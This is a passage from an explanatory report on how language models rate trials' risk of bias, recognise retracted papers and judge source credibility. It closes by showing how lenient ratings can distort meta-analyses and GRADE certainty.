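| Review authors | 28 | 16 | 6 (12%) |
| Panel | 15 | 24 | 11 (22%) |
| o3 | 12 | 21 | 17 (34%) |

Compared with the review authors, o3 was stricter on 26 trials and more lenient on 6. Compared with the panel, the same o3 ratings were stricter on 18 trials and more lenient on 9. On the same 0-to-2 scale, o3 was on average 0.54 points stricter than the review authors but 0.18 points stricter than the panel, so about two-thirds of its apparent strictness disappears when the panel is the reference.

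Published ratings may therefore be lenient themselves, which would make any model scored against them look too strict. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that review authors have an incentive to rate trials leniently because it makes their conclusions look firmer, but this can't be tested with the study's data. The review authors may also have known things about their field that a panel covering 50 subspecialties missed.

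o3's strictness did not make it good at finding the worst trials. It caught only 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials. With so few trials, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 17% to 77%. It rated two of the six it missed as low risk and the other four as some concerns. If o3 had handed out its 17 high ratings at random, it would still have caught three or four of the 11. The review authors also caught 5, but they needed only six high ratings to do it.

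### Studies of chemical exposure

Adam and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of the health effects of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. They used the Navigation Guide, which rates risk of bias as low, probably low, probably high or high. The model received the same guidance as the two human reviewers and the passages those reviewers had picked out for each of eight domains. This produced 1,007 ratings to compare.

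GPT-5-mini was stricter than the reviewers' consensus in 32.6% of ratings and more lenient in 2.9%, or about 11 strict errors for every lenient one. But the mix of studies matters even more here than it did for GPT-4o. The reviewers had rated 924 of the 1,007 "low", which left no room for leniency, and none "high", so GPT-5-mini could err in either direction on only 83. On those, it was more often lenient than strict, with 29 lenient errors (35%) and at most 19 strict ones.

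It also did worse on the riskier studies. It matched the reviewers exactly on 66% of the "low" ratings, 40% of the "probably low" ones and 48% of the "probably high" ones. It moved 10 of the 25 "probably high" ratings to the low side of the scale. Gemini-3, which the researchers ran as a check in January 2026, gave similar results.

The next table applies the same correction to each test. It includes the first run of o3-mini-high by Lai, Lin and Liu, who counted "some concerns" and "high" as one category.

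| Test | What the model read | Strict errors, where possible | Lenient errors, where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, GPT-4o | Methods section | 7 of 22 (32%) | 30 of 63 (48%) |
| Gandhi and colleagues, o3 against the panel | Full article | 18 of 39 (46%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Gandhi and colleagues, o3 against review authors | Full article | 26 of 44 (59%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Lai, Lin and Liu, o3-mini-high | Full article | 27 of 114 (24%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |
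| Adam and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Selected passages | 327 of 1,003 (33%) | 29 of 83 (35%) |

The percentages are still rough, because a trial at the end of a scale leaves more room for error than one in the middle. Three of the four models were strict by raw counts, but only o3 was clearly strict by percentages. o3-mini-high leaned slightly towards leniency, and GPT-5-mini was about even.

### Systematic reviews and economic studies

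Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, had four chatbots appraise 20 systematic reviews using ROBIS, which rates a review's risk of bias, and AMSTAR 2, which rates how much confidence its results deserve. Gemini came closest to the human experts, with an accuracy of 58% on ROBIS and 70% on AMSTAR 2. Some of the chatbots were too lenient, underestimating the risk of bias or overestimating the confidence a review deserved. The study covered only 20 reviews and only some of the chatbots erred this way, so it suggests that chatbots can be too lenient but doesn't reliably estimate how often they are.

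On health-economic studies, by contrast, GPT-4o was stricter than the human reviewers. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* (Dun, Couperus and colleagues, 2025) used it to check 110 papers against CHEERS, a 26-item list of what an economic evaluation should report. GPT-4o credited the average paper with 16.1 items, while the human average was either 17.3 or 20.3. The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, so their average depended on which reviewer the researchers followed for each item.

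GPT-4o was lenient on background and objectives, which it rated adequate in almost every paper, including papers that the reviewers thought fell short. But it often failed to credit papers for discussing how costs and benefits fall on different groups or how patients had been involved, topics that authors tend to mention only in passing. It also didn't see the supplementary files, which may have contained some of the items it judged missing.

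CHEERS measures reporting, so these results offer little evidence about bias. If a paper doesn't mention something, it fails the item, whereas a risk-of-bias rater has to decide what the omission probably means. The reviewers also saw GPT-4o's answers as they scored them, which could have drawn their judgements towards the model's and made the gap between them look smaller than it was.

### Strict at one threshold and lenient at the next

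A scale with three ratings has two thresholds, one between "low risk" and "some concerns" and another between "some concerns" and "high risk". A model can be strict at the first and lenient at the second.

Suppose reviewers rate 40 trials "low risk", 30 "some concerns" and 30 "high risk", and a model rates all 100 "some concerns". The model makes 40 strict errors and 30 lenient ones, so on average it looks slightly strict. It flags every trial that has a problem but identifies none of the high-risk ones. A researcher who merges "some concerns" with "high risk" would call the model very strict, and one who merges "some concerns" with "low risk" would call it very lenient.

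Real models do something similar in a milder form, favouring the middle rating. In *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025) had a customised version of GPT-4 apply RoB 2 to 36 public health trials in February 2024. Across 216 domain and overall ratings, it chose "some concerns" 85 times against the researchers' 63, "low" 119 times against 129, and "high" 12 times against 24. The differences were not statistically significant, but the pattern recurs in larger tests. In the comparison by Nyrhi and colleagues, Grok 3 flagged 94% of the trials that had any concern but identified only 20% of the high-risk ones.

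The pattern appears even in the data from Rose and colleagues, where GPT-4o seemed simply lenient. At the lower threshold, it rated 5 of the 12 low-risk trials (42%) as riskier and 17 of the 63 others (27%) as low-risk, so it was if anything too strict. At the upper threshold, it missed 25 of the 53 high-risk trials (47%) and wrongly rated only 2 of the other 22 (9%) as high-risk.

Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o's RoB 2 judgments with those of Cochrane authors. At the upper threshold, GPT-4o caught 53% of the high-risk studies, with a specificity of 99%. The two tests used different tools and prompts, but in both GPT-4o missed nearly half of the high-risk studies and rarely flagged other studies by mistake.

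o3 does not fit as neatly, because it gave false alarms at both thresholds. It flagged 8 of the panel's 15 low-risk trials, and it rated 12 trials high that the panel had not. What it shares with the other models is that it missed about half of the high-risk trials. Some of those misses may be mistakes in the reference, since the few trials that people rate high are bound to include some that another team would not. For a reviewer who wants to keep the worst trials out of an analysis, a model's average strictness is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is.

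### Explanations for the differences

Comparing a lenient GPT-4o with a strict o3 can't show what causes either tendency, because the two tests also differed in the amount of text, tools, prompts and reference ratings they used. Reviewers had rated 71% of the trials in the GPT-4o test high risk, but only 12% of those in the o3 test. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because fewer things change at once.

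The choice of human ratings used as the reference has the clearest effect on how lenient or strict a model appears. Gandhi and colleagues compared one set of o3 ratings with two sets of human ratings, so the fall from 0.54 to 0.18 can only come from differences between the human ratings. In Adam and colleagues' study, a subject expert re-examined the 85 cases where GPT-5-mini and the reviewers gave ratings on opposite sides of the scale. The model was stricter in 75 of them. The expert's new rating fell on the reviewers' side in 47 cases and on the model's side in 38, so a good share of the model's apparent strictness was probably justified. However, the expert knew which rating came from the model and read both sets of reasons, and could have been persuaded by reasons that were well written but wrong.

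Cochrane's ratings could have made GPT-4o look more lenient than it is. The outside panel that re-rated the physical therapy trials rated the risk of bias "high" less than half as often as the Cochrane authors had, and "unclear" far more often. If the reviewers in the test by Rose and colleagues used "high" as readily as those Cochrane authors, some of the 13 trials that GPT-4o moved from "high" to "unclear" would not count as errors when compared with another team's ratings.

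#### When the article doesn't say

Models and people also treat missing information differently. Adam and colleagues read GPT-5-mini's reasons wherever it disagreed with the reviewers. Averaged across domains, about 40% of the conflicts arose because the model marked a study down for something the article left out, while the reviewers assumed that the study's researchers had done it properly. For selective reporting, GPT-5-mini rated 54 studies one step away from the reviewers, and it had marked down 52 of these for lacking a published protocol. Adam and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its rating, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

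A model that keeps close to the text of a trial report could be too strict at one threshold and too lenient at the other. In RoB 2, missing information often leads to a rating of "some concerns". To rate a trial "high", a reviewer usually has to conclude that something went wrong or probably affected the result, and trial reports seldom admit this. The model would therefore rate sound but badly described trials as "some concerns" rather than "low", and give seriously flawed trials the same rating rather than "high".

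Missing information in the trial articles can't explain all of o3's high-risk ratings. On randomisation, o3 rated nine trials high risk, while the panel gave that rating to three. An article that doesn't mention concealment normally leads only to "some concerns" in that domain, unless the groups also differ suspiciously at the start. For most of the extra high ratings, o3 must have either found a problem that the panel missed or misapplied the tool.

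GPT-4o appears to have treated missing information in the opposite way. It rated 24 of the 75 trials low risk overall, although the prompt allowed that rating only if all seven domains were low risk. One domain covered missing outcome data, and methods sections seldom report how many people dropped out, because that is a result. GPT-4o could have answered "insufficient information" for any domain. Given how many trials it rated low risk, it must often have assumed low risk when information was missing or ignored the rule for overall ratings.

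#### How much the model reads

The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's leniency is that it couldn't see the flaws. The Cochrane reviewers had the whole article and sometimes the protocol, which would reveal a heavy loss of participants or a switched outcome. This probably explains some of the leniency, but Rose and colleagues did not test GPT-4o on the same trials with the full text, so they can't say how much.

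Adam and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on passages chosen by people and, in a second analysis, on full articles from which it chose its own passages. With full articles, exact agreement with the reviewers rose from 64.5% to 74.4%, and strict errors fell from 327 to at most 258. But the reported agreement and kappa imply that GPT-5-mini put only about 5 of the 25 "probably high" ratings on the high side of the scale, compared with 15 when people had chosen the passages. It was more lenient with full articles, which is the reverse of what the GPT-4o result would suggest. The two conditions differed in more than length, since the model also had to find the evidence in the full articles. A flaw is probably easier to overlook in a whole article than in a passage that a reviewer has already picked out.

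#### Prompts and models

Gandhi and colleagues mainly blame their prompt, which instructed o3 to rely strictly on what the article reported and not to speculate. They had switched on web browsing so that o3 could look up registry entries, as the panel did, but they think the instruction made it less likely to do so. They had no record of its searches and did not try another wording. The explanation is plausible for selective reporting, where a registry entry can settle the question, but less convincing for randomisation, where registry entries are less helpful. In the published ratings for randomisation, o3 was stricter than the panel on 14 trials and more lenient on 4, a bigger imbalance than the 12 and 5 for selective reporting.

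The strict results from Gandhi and colleagues and from Nyrhi and colleagues also aren't fully independent, because both teams adapted the prompt from the 2024 test with the McMaster tool. Anything in that prompt that encourages strictness could have affected both. To find out, someone would have to run one model on the same trials with a cautious prompt and a generous one, and count the errors in each direction.

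Models differ in strictness even when given the same prompt. In Nyrhi and colleagues' test, Gemini Flash 2.0 flagged 47% of the trials with any concern, while the other three models flagged at least 94%. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be less likely to condemn a study because developers train them to avoid harsh or offensive answers. That would fit the low use of "high" by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but o3 also had safety training and used "high" more than either group of people did.

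The difference between lenient and strict models may not come from their generation, even though GPT-4o came before o3 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o itself was lenient on trials and strict on economic papers, so the direction of error can change with the task even when the model stays the same. Nagao and Kawakita come closest to a fair test of model generation, because they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same trials and the same prompt. But they measured how well each model agreed with human reviewers, which doesn't show whether its errors were lenient or strict.

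## Tests on retracted papers, news outlets and web pages

Retracted papers are one of the firmer standards for testing a model, because the journal has withdrawn each one and published a notice that anyone can look up. Testers can check whether the model warns users not to rely on these papers.

A retraction notice is still an imperfect guide to whether a paper's findings are false, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing consent. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to classify 16,663 retraction notices and attributed 1,540 of them, or 9%, to fraud. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite an older analysis that put the share at 43%. The two figures probably differ because the researchers studied different papers and read vague notices differently.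 Mo and colleagues also report an average of 34 months between publication and retraction, so a paper without a notice may still be retracted later.

### What models remember about retractions

In September 2024, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the research quality of 217 papers (*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, 2025). They started from a list of retracted or questioned papers and picked those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because the problems with those papers were the most likely to appear in a model's training data. Journals had retracted or withdrawn about 70% of them outright, and had replaced, corrected or flagged most of the rest.

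GPT-4o-mini graded 217 papers 30 times each on the four-star scale that the UK uses to assess university research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. Of the papers, 190 averaged at least 2.5 stars, and 73% averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

The test was hard for the model because it saw only titles and abstracts, had no web search, and was asked about the papers' quality, not whether they had been retracted. Its training cutoff explains little, because only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after that date.

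The test mistakenly included two other papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. GPT-4o-mini gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13. It could apparently use a notice in the text, but a title and abstract weren't enough for it to recall one.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were positive, and only 7 said that the claim was false. Some of the positive answers may have been right, since a claim from a retracted paper can still be true. But the model also endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah species that was based on a single forged fossil, although the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. It was more cautious about COVID-19. Of the five claims it consistently rejected or doubted, three were about ivermectin, face masks or vaccines.

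Asking models directly about retraction helps a little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access whether journals had retracted 161 of the same well-known papers. GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B for 16% and DeepSeek R1 for 12%. All three were right about the same 14 papers, while less than one such match would be expected by chance. This suggests they had learned something about a few cases. Even then, the reasons they gave for the retraction were usually wrong.

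False alarms were rare. When Thelwall put the same question about sound papers from eight journals, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. But because retractions are also rare, even this error rate could produce more false warnings than correct ones. At the rate Mo and colleagues report, 100,000 papers would include about 110 retracted ones. A model that caught 18% of those would give about 20 correct warnings and 57 false ones. The real balance would probably be worse, because the models were most likely to have information about famous retractions.

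One likely reason for these gaps is that training text often lacks retraction notices. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did most of the checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. A separate test on legal texts did not show that errors in training data cause models' wrong answers, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

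Gracia showed that models can use a label when they get one. He gave five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union law, one as first published and one as officially corrected, and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage carried its date and the label "original text" or "corrigendum" (an official correction), the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the question very easy, but a retraction notice helps a reader in roughly the same way.

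### Tools that can search

A chatbot with web access can look up a retraction instead of having to remember it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested whether free tools do so. Between June and September 2025, they gave each of nine tools five requests about each of 15 retracted papers. The first two asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles, without naming the paper. The third asked for a summary of the paper, the fourth asked whether the journal had retracted it, and the fifth asked why. They marked an answer wrong if it used the paper without a warning or only remarked vaguely that the paper was "controversial".

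| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers cited without a warning in the overview or list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three are products made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these products search fixed databases that fall behind the official record, while general chatbots search more widely.

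The scoring can be too strict or too lenient. A tool needed five right answers out of five, but the fifth request gave away the answer to the fourth. A tool also got credit for an overview that left the paper out, whether it had recognised the retraction or just failed to find the paper. Nobody asked the tools whether sound papers had been retracted, so the results don't show how often they wrongly report a retraction.

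*MIT Technology Review* found a similar problem in June 2025, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit relied on 5 of the papers without mentioning their retractions, Perplexity on 11, Ai2 ScholarQA on 17 and Consensus on 18. Consensus has since added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and the Retraction Watch database, so its 2025 result may no longer hold.

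*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may only mean that it didn't find the retracted papers.

A search tool's warnings about retracted papers seem to depend heavily on what its database records. In an informal comparison, *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Tay tested tools on two retracted papers, one widely discussed and one obscure. Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the widely discussed paper, apparently because later articles had criticised it, but summarised the obscure one without a warning. Undermind flagged only the obscure one, because its database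 had "RETRACTED" in that paper's title but not in the other's. The "deep research" modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the open web at length, flagged both.

Models can also miss retractions in uploaded files. When Tay gave the retracted paper to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a PDF and asked for a summary, neither gave a warning, even when the PDF had a retraction stamp across every page. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but this result matters for appraisal because reviewers who ask a model for a risk-of-bias rating usually supply the article themselves. A reviewer could easily avoid the problem by having ordinary software look up the paper's identifier in the Retraction Watch database before the model reads it.

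### Why a fabricated trial can look sound

A lookup finds only papers that a journal has already acted on. To catch other unreliable papers, a model or a person would have to notice something wrong in the paper itself, and a competent forgery may have no visible flaws.

The standard forensic tests look for inconsistencies. GRIM checks whether a reported average is possible. For example, if 28 patients rate their pain in whole numbers, the average can't be 3.45, because a total of 96 gives 3.43 and a total of 97 gives 3.46. Statcheck recalculates p-values from other numbers in the paper. These tests catch careless fabrication and honest mistakes. As Mo and colleagues point out, they miss fraud when someone invents plausible patient data and calculates the statistics from it correctly. A language model can now help write such a paper.

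Individual patient records can reveal more than the article alone. Mo and colleagues describe an audit by the journal *Anaesthesia* that found false data in 44% of 153 submitted trials for which the editors had these records. Reviewers seldom have them, and a model that reads only the published article doesn't have them either.

Asking a model to read more critically may produce little except unfounded criticism. Thelwall gave his three models the full text of thousands of published papers and asked whether each contained clear errors of method, telling them to leave out anything they were unsure of. Depending on the journal, DeepSeek R1 reported clear errors in 58% to 86% of papers, GPT-OSS 120B in 58% to 95%, and Gemma 3 in at least 97%. Thelwall checked the claims about 30 papers and found only two plausible claims. The same models almost never called a sound paper retracted, so their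 answers depended far more on the wording of the question than on the quality of the paper.

A study by Wilkinson's team at the University of Manchester found that a good risk-of-bias rating doesn't help much either. While developing a tool to assess trustworthiness, the team's assessors tried 72 possible checks on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. They had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials and serious concerns about another 6. Journals had published a retraction or formal warning for only two of those 30.

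The team then compared these concerns with the reviews' published RoB 1 ratings and found only one association, in the opposite direction to the one expected. For allocation concealment, assessors had concerns more often about trials rated at low or unclear risk than about trials rated at high risk. This would make sense if fabricators describe excellent methods, but the study is too small to establish that. The assessors also found many of the checks hard to apply and may have been too suspicious of some trials. Still, a model that matched Cochrane's risk-of-bias ratings perfectly would probably be little better at spotting invented trials.

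### The 21 checks of INSPECT-SR

In *INSPECT-SR*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) describe the finished tool of the same name. They narrowed the list of checks with a two-round survey of more than 130 experts and then a series of meetings. According to Mo and colleagues, Cochrane endorsed the tool in October 2025.

| Domain | What the checks look for |
|---|---|
| Post-publication notices (3) | A retraction; an expression of concern or similar notice; concerns about the team's other studies |
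| Conduct, governance and transparency (5) | Problems with ethical approval; late or missing registration; conflicts with the registry entry; implausible recruitment; methods that the reported resources couldn't support |
| Text and figures (2) | Copied or incompatible text; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results (11) | Participants who don't fit the entry criteria; implausible group sizes; implausible starting characteristics; conflicts between text, tables and figures; implausible dropout; inconsistent participant numbers; implausible outcomes; impossible averages or variances; statistical errors; other contradictions; conflicts between publications about the same trial |

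Reviewers answer each check with yes, no, unclear or not applicable, then judge whether they have no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns about each domain and about the trial as a whole. Unlike RoB 2, INSPECT-SR has no algorithm for turning these answers into ratings. A retraction alone would usually justify serious concerns, and the reviewer can stop there. Wilkinson and colleagues advise reviewers to use the tool before they assess risk of bias, to exclude trials that raise serious concerns, and to test whether the results change without the trials that raise some concerns. When 40 users tested the tool, they took a median of 45 minutes per trial.

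Software can do many of the checks. It can look up retractions, compare a registration date with the start of recruitment, search for copied text and images, and test whether an average is arithmetically possible. A language model can find the necessary dates and numbers in the article. It could also compare the outcomes in the registry with those in the publication, which people still mostly do by hand. Mo and colleagues cite a project that made this comparison for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that, on average, more than five new outcomes per trial had been added without disclosure.

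Plausibility checks are harder to automate. Judging whether one clinic could have recruited 300 patients with a rare disease in six months requires knowledge of the disease and the clinic. A model may have some of that knowledge, but a confident answer isn't evidence that it does. Thelwall's results on "clear errors" are a reason to test the model before relying on its judgment.

#### An AI tool for four of the checks

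*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes INSPECT-AI, a tool that covers the three checks on notices and the one on registration. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, extracts the registration number and the trial dates from a PDF. Ordinary software then searches databases of retractions, reader comments and trial registrations, and fixed rules turn the results into suggested answers. For example, if the registry entry is dated after recruitment began, the tool suggests a concern. A reviewer can accept or change each suggestion.

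Thirteen volunteers tried the tool in October and November 2025, and the developers' own experts added assessments. Reviewers gave the same answer as the tool in 444 of 514 cases, or 86%. When more than one reviewer assessed a paper, the developers could also compare the reviewers with each other.

| Check | Reviewer disagreed with the tool | Reviewers disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 11 of 129 (9%) | 3 of 18 |
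| Other notices | 5 of 127 (4%) | 3 of 19 |
| The team's other studies | 20 of 128 (16%) | 1 of 18 |
| Registration | 34 of 130 (26%) | 10 of 18 |

The 86% is probably too high, because reviewers saw the tool's suggestion before they answered. Markovic and colleagues suspect that this affected even the check for retractions, which should be a factual question. The tool relies on the PDF and the Retraction Watch database because publishers' websites block it. Under the guidance, reviewers should check the publisher's site themselves, but some seem to have skipped that step and accepted the suggestion.

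When checking the team's other studies, the tool mistakenly linked an author to a retraction by a computer engineer with the same name, and the reviewer overruled it. In another case, it flagged a correction that had only added a missing acknowledgement. False alarms like these concern people's reputations and can do more harm than a wrong rating for missing data.

Registration caused the most disagreement because it requires judging whether the dates are acceptable, not just reading them. The reviewers disagreed with each other in more than half of the cases, so it is hard to say what the right answer was. The overall judgement can vary just as much. One paper received eight assessments that included all three ratings.

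Retraction status can't reliably settle such disagreements, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn against treating it as the correct answer for INSPECT-SR. Journals' retraction decisions are partly arbitrary, so a model that raises serious concerns about an unretracted trial may have found a problem the editors missed. Tests of AI on the harder checks will therefore probably need a panel of experts, despite the problems with panels.

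### Judging by reputation and judging by content

A model that can't find a fault in a paper may rely on the author's name instead. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Metze and colleagues tested in 2025 whether 21 chatbots could identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Another fifty were papers by Boldt that journals had not retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt.

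On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, which suggests that they partly judged the papers by their author. There is some basis for this, since INSPECT-SR also includes questions about a team's other work. But under INSPECT-SR, a bad record is a reason to look more closely, while the chatbots stated as fact that a journal had retracted the paper.

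When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had become vaguer, describing a paper as "worth double-checking", for example. Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They are at least more honest than a false claim of retraction, but they leave the author to do all the checking.

Reputation matters even more for news outlets, which have no protocol or trial registry to check. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news websites. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts and 0.79 with one another, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models more often gave no rating because they had too little information about an outlet, while smaller ones made more mistakes.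 When rating American outlets, all nine models favoured liberal ones.

The models probably agree so closely because they learned the same reputations from similar training text, so here too their consensus would be a poor check. Their errors also go in both directions, since a model with a political bias rates some outlets too leniently and others too strictly.

A model that reads a news site's articles may judge them differently from a careful reader. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) compared six models' verdicts on news sites with professional ratings and with the verdicts of ordinary people. The models and the people followed the same steps of choosing criteria, looking at the site's content and explaining their verdicts. The models often agreed with the professional ratings but used different criteria from the people. Loru and colleagues think the models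 respond partly to wording that tends to appear in reliable or unreliable sources, and so confuse how a text is written with whether it is reliable. If so, a dishonest site could improve its rating by changing its style.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied which web pages sway models' answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected real pages that gave opposite answers, and edited some to see which features made the difference. The models' answers depended heavily on how closely a page matched the question, and little on features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

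One of these results suggests that models pay too much attention to style and the other that they pay too little, but the tasks were different. Loru's models had to say whether a source was reliable, while Wan's had to answer a question from conflicting sources. A model may be able to give a reasonable credibility rating when asked and still not use that judgement when it answers an ordinary question. Search tools mostly answer questions rather than rate sources, so a page written to match a popular question could influence their answers more than a better source that discusses the subject in more general terms.

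## How lenient appraisal affects meta-analyses and guidelines

An overly lenient rating does harm only if someone acts on it. Reviewers use ratings of trials to choose which ones to pool and to judge how certain the result is. Guideline panels then use that judgment to decide how strongly to recommend a treatment.

### From a rating to a recommendation

Some review teams leave high-risk trials out of the meta-analysis. Others pool all the trials and then run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation without the doubtful ones to see whether the result holds. For its sensitivity analysis, *Motivational interviewing increases physical activity for adults with low back pain* classed a trial as high risk if even one domain was high risk.

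Reviewers also use the ratings in GRADE, which classes the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower it if the trials are at risk of bias or fit the question poorly, if the results are inconsistent or imprecise, or if unfavourable studies probably went unpublished.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the risk-of-bias step. Reviewers sort the trials into low and high risk and check how much weight each group carries in the pooled result. If the high-risk trials dominate (at least 55% or more than 65% of the weight, depending on the team's preferred threshold), reviewers normally pool all the trials and lower the certainty of the evidence. Otherwise, they compare the two groups' results. If the results differ substantially, they use only the low-risk trials, and if the results are similar,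 they pool all the trials. They don't lower the certainty in either case.

One of their examples is a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.00 day in three trials at low risk of bias and by 4.41 days in six trials at high risk, so the reviewers relied on the first figure. If a lenient appraiser had rated all nine trials as low risk, the pooled figure would have been about two days, based on the trials' weights, and the reviewers would have had no reason to lower the certainty of the evidence because of risk of bias.

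Review teams differ in how they sort studies by risk of bias. In the reviews that Guyatt and colleagues cite, one team rated a study high risk overall if a single item was high risk, another required two of seven items, and a third required three of eight. Teams that use RoB 2 must also decide whether to group trials rated "some concerns" with the low-risk or the high-risk ones. If a model favours that middle rating, this choice largely determines whether flawed trials are treated as low risk or sound ones as high risk.

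Other teams use simpler rules. *The Effects of Mindfulness‐Based Programs on Pain‐Related Cognitions* lowered the certainty of evidence one level if more than 25% of participants came from high-risk trials. *Effect of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists on major adverse cardiovascular events* did not lower it for risk of bias, because every trial had been rated low risk. A model that rated every trial low risk would also leave the certainty unchanged, however biased the trials were.

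According to Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), guideline panels should generally make a strong recommendation only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. When certainty is low, the recommendation is nearly always conditional, meaning that the right choice depends more on the patient. Lowering certainty from high to moderate therefore doesn't rule out a strong recommendation. An overly lenient appraisal is more likely to change the recommendation when another problem, such as imprecision, has already lowered certainty to moderate.

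### Ten trials, four of them flawed

An invented example shows how many appraisal errors it takes to change a meta-analysis's result. Ten trials of equal size test whether a drug prevents deaths. Each reports a risk ratio, which is the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no difference. Meta-analyses average the logarithms of these ratios. Six trials are sound and have a log risk ratio of 0, while the other four are flawed and have a log risk ratio of −0.40, equivalent to a risk ratio of 0.67. Each trial's log risk ratio has a standard error of 0.20, a measure of how far chance could have moved it.

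If the appraiser misses *k* of the flawed trials, the pooled log risk ratio of the trials rated low risk is −0.40*k* / (6 + *k*), and its standard error is 0.20 / √(6 + *k*). The last column gives the result of a test for a difference between the trials rated low risk and those rated high risk.

| Flawed trials missed | Risk ratio in trials rated low risk (95% interval) | p-value for the difference |
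|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (0.85–1.17) | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.94 (0.81–1.10) | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.90 (0.79–1.04) | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.88 (0.77–1.00) | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.85 (0.75–0.96) | No trials left to compare |

With correct ratings, the flawed trials carry 40% of the weight and their results clearly differ from the rest. Reviewers who follow Core GRADE would set them aside and conclude that the drug makes no difference, without lowering their certainty for risk of bias. If the appraiser misses the flaws in all four, the drug appears to prevent 15% of deaths. Applying GRADE would not reveal the error, because every trial is rated at low risk of bias. The confidence interval excludes 1, so reviewers who ask only whether there is any benefit would see no imprecision. I², the usual measure of inconsistency, is only 6%.

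Missing two high-risk trials can be enough for a false benefit to be rated as high-certainty evidence. The two groups then differ with a p-value of 0.058, and reviewers who treat that as no real difference would pool all ten trials, still get 0.85, and leave the certainty unchanged. Under the 25% rule from the mindfulness review, the certainty would also stay high, because the two trials still rated high risk would include only 20% of the participants. Even perfect ratings would only have lowered the certainty to moderate under that rule, without removing the false benefit.

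In the tests described earlier, several models missed about half of the high-risk trials. If a model has a 50% chance of missing each flawed trial, independently of the others, it will miss at least two in 69% of reviews that contain four flawed trials, and at least three in 31%. However, trials of one treatment often share a flaw, such as patients who know which treatment they received and rate their own pain. A model that misjudges that flaw once will probably misjudge it every time. In the extreme case, where the model judges all four trials the same way, it will miss all four in half of the reviews.

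The example is tidier than real data. If −0.40 and 0 were the true effects, and chance scattered the published results around them, I² for all ten trials would exceed 50% almost half the time. Some reviewers would then lower the certainty for inconsistency, or use a method that widens the interval to include 1. So reviewers using GRADE can sometimes pick up a lenient error indirectly, but they wouldn't know that flawed trials had caused the inconsistency.

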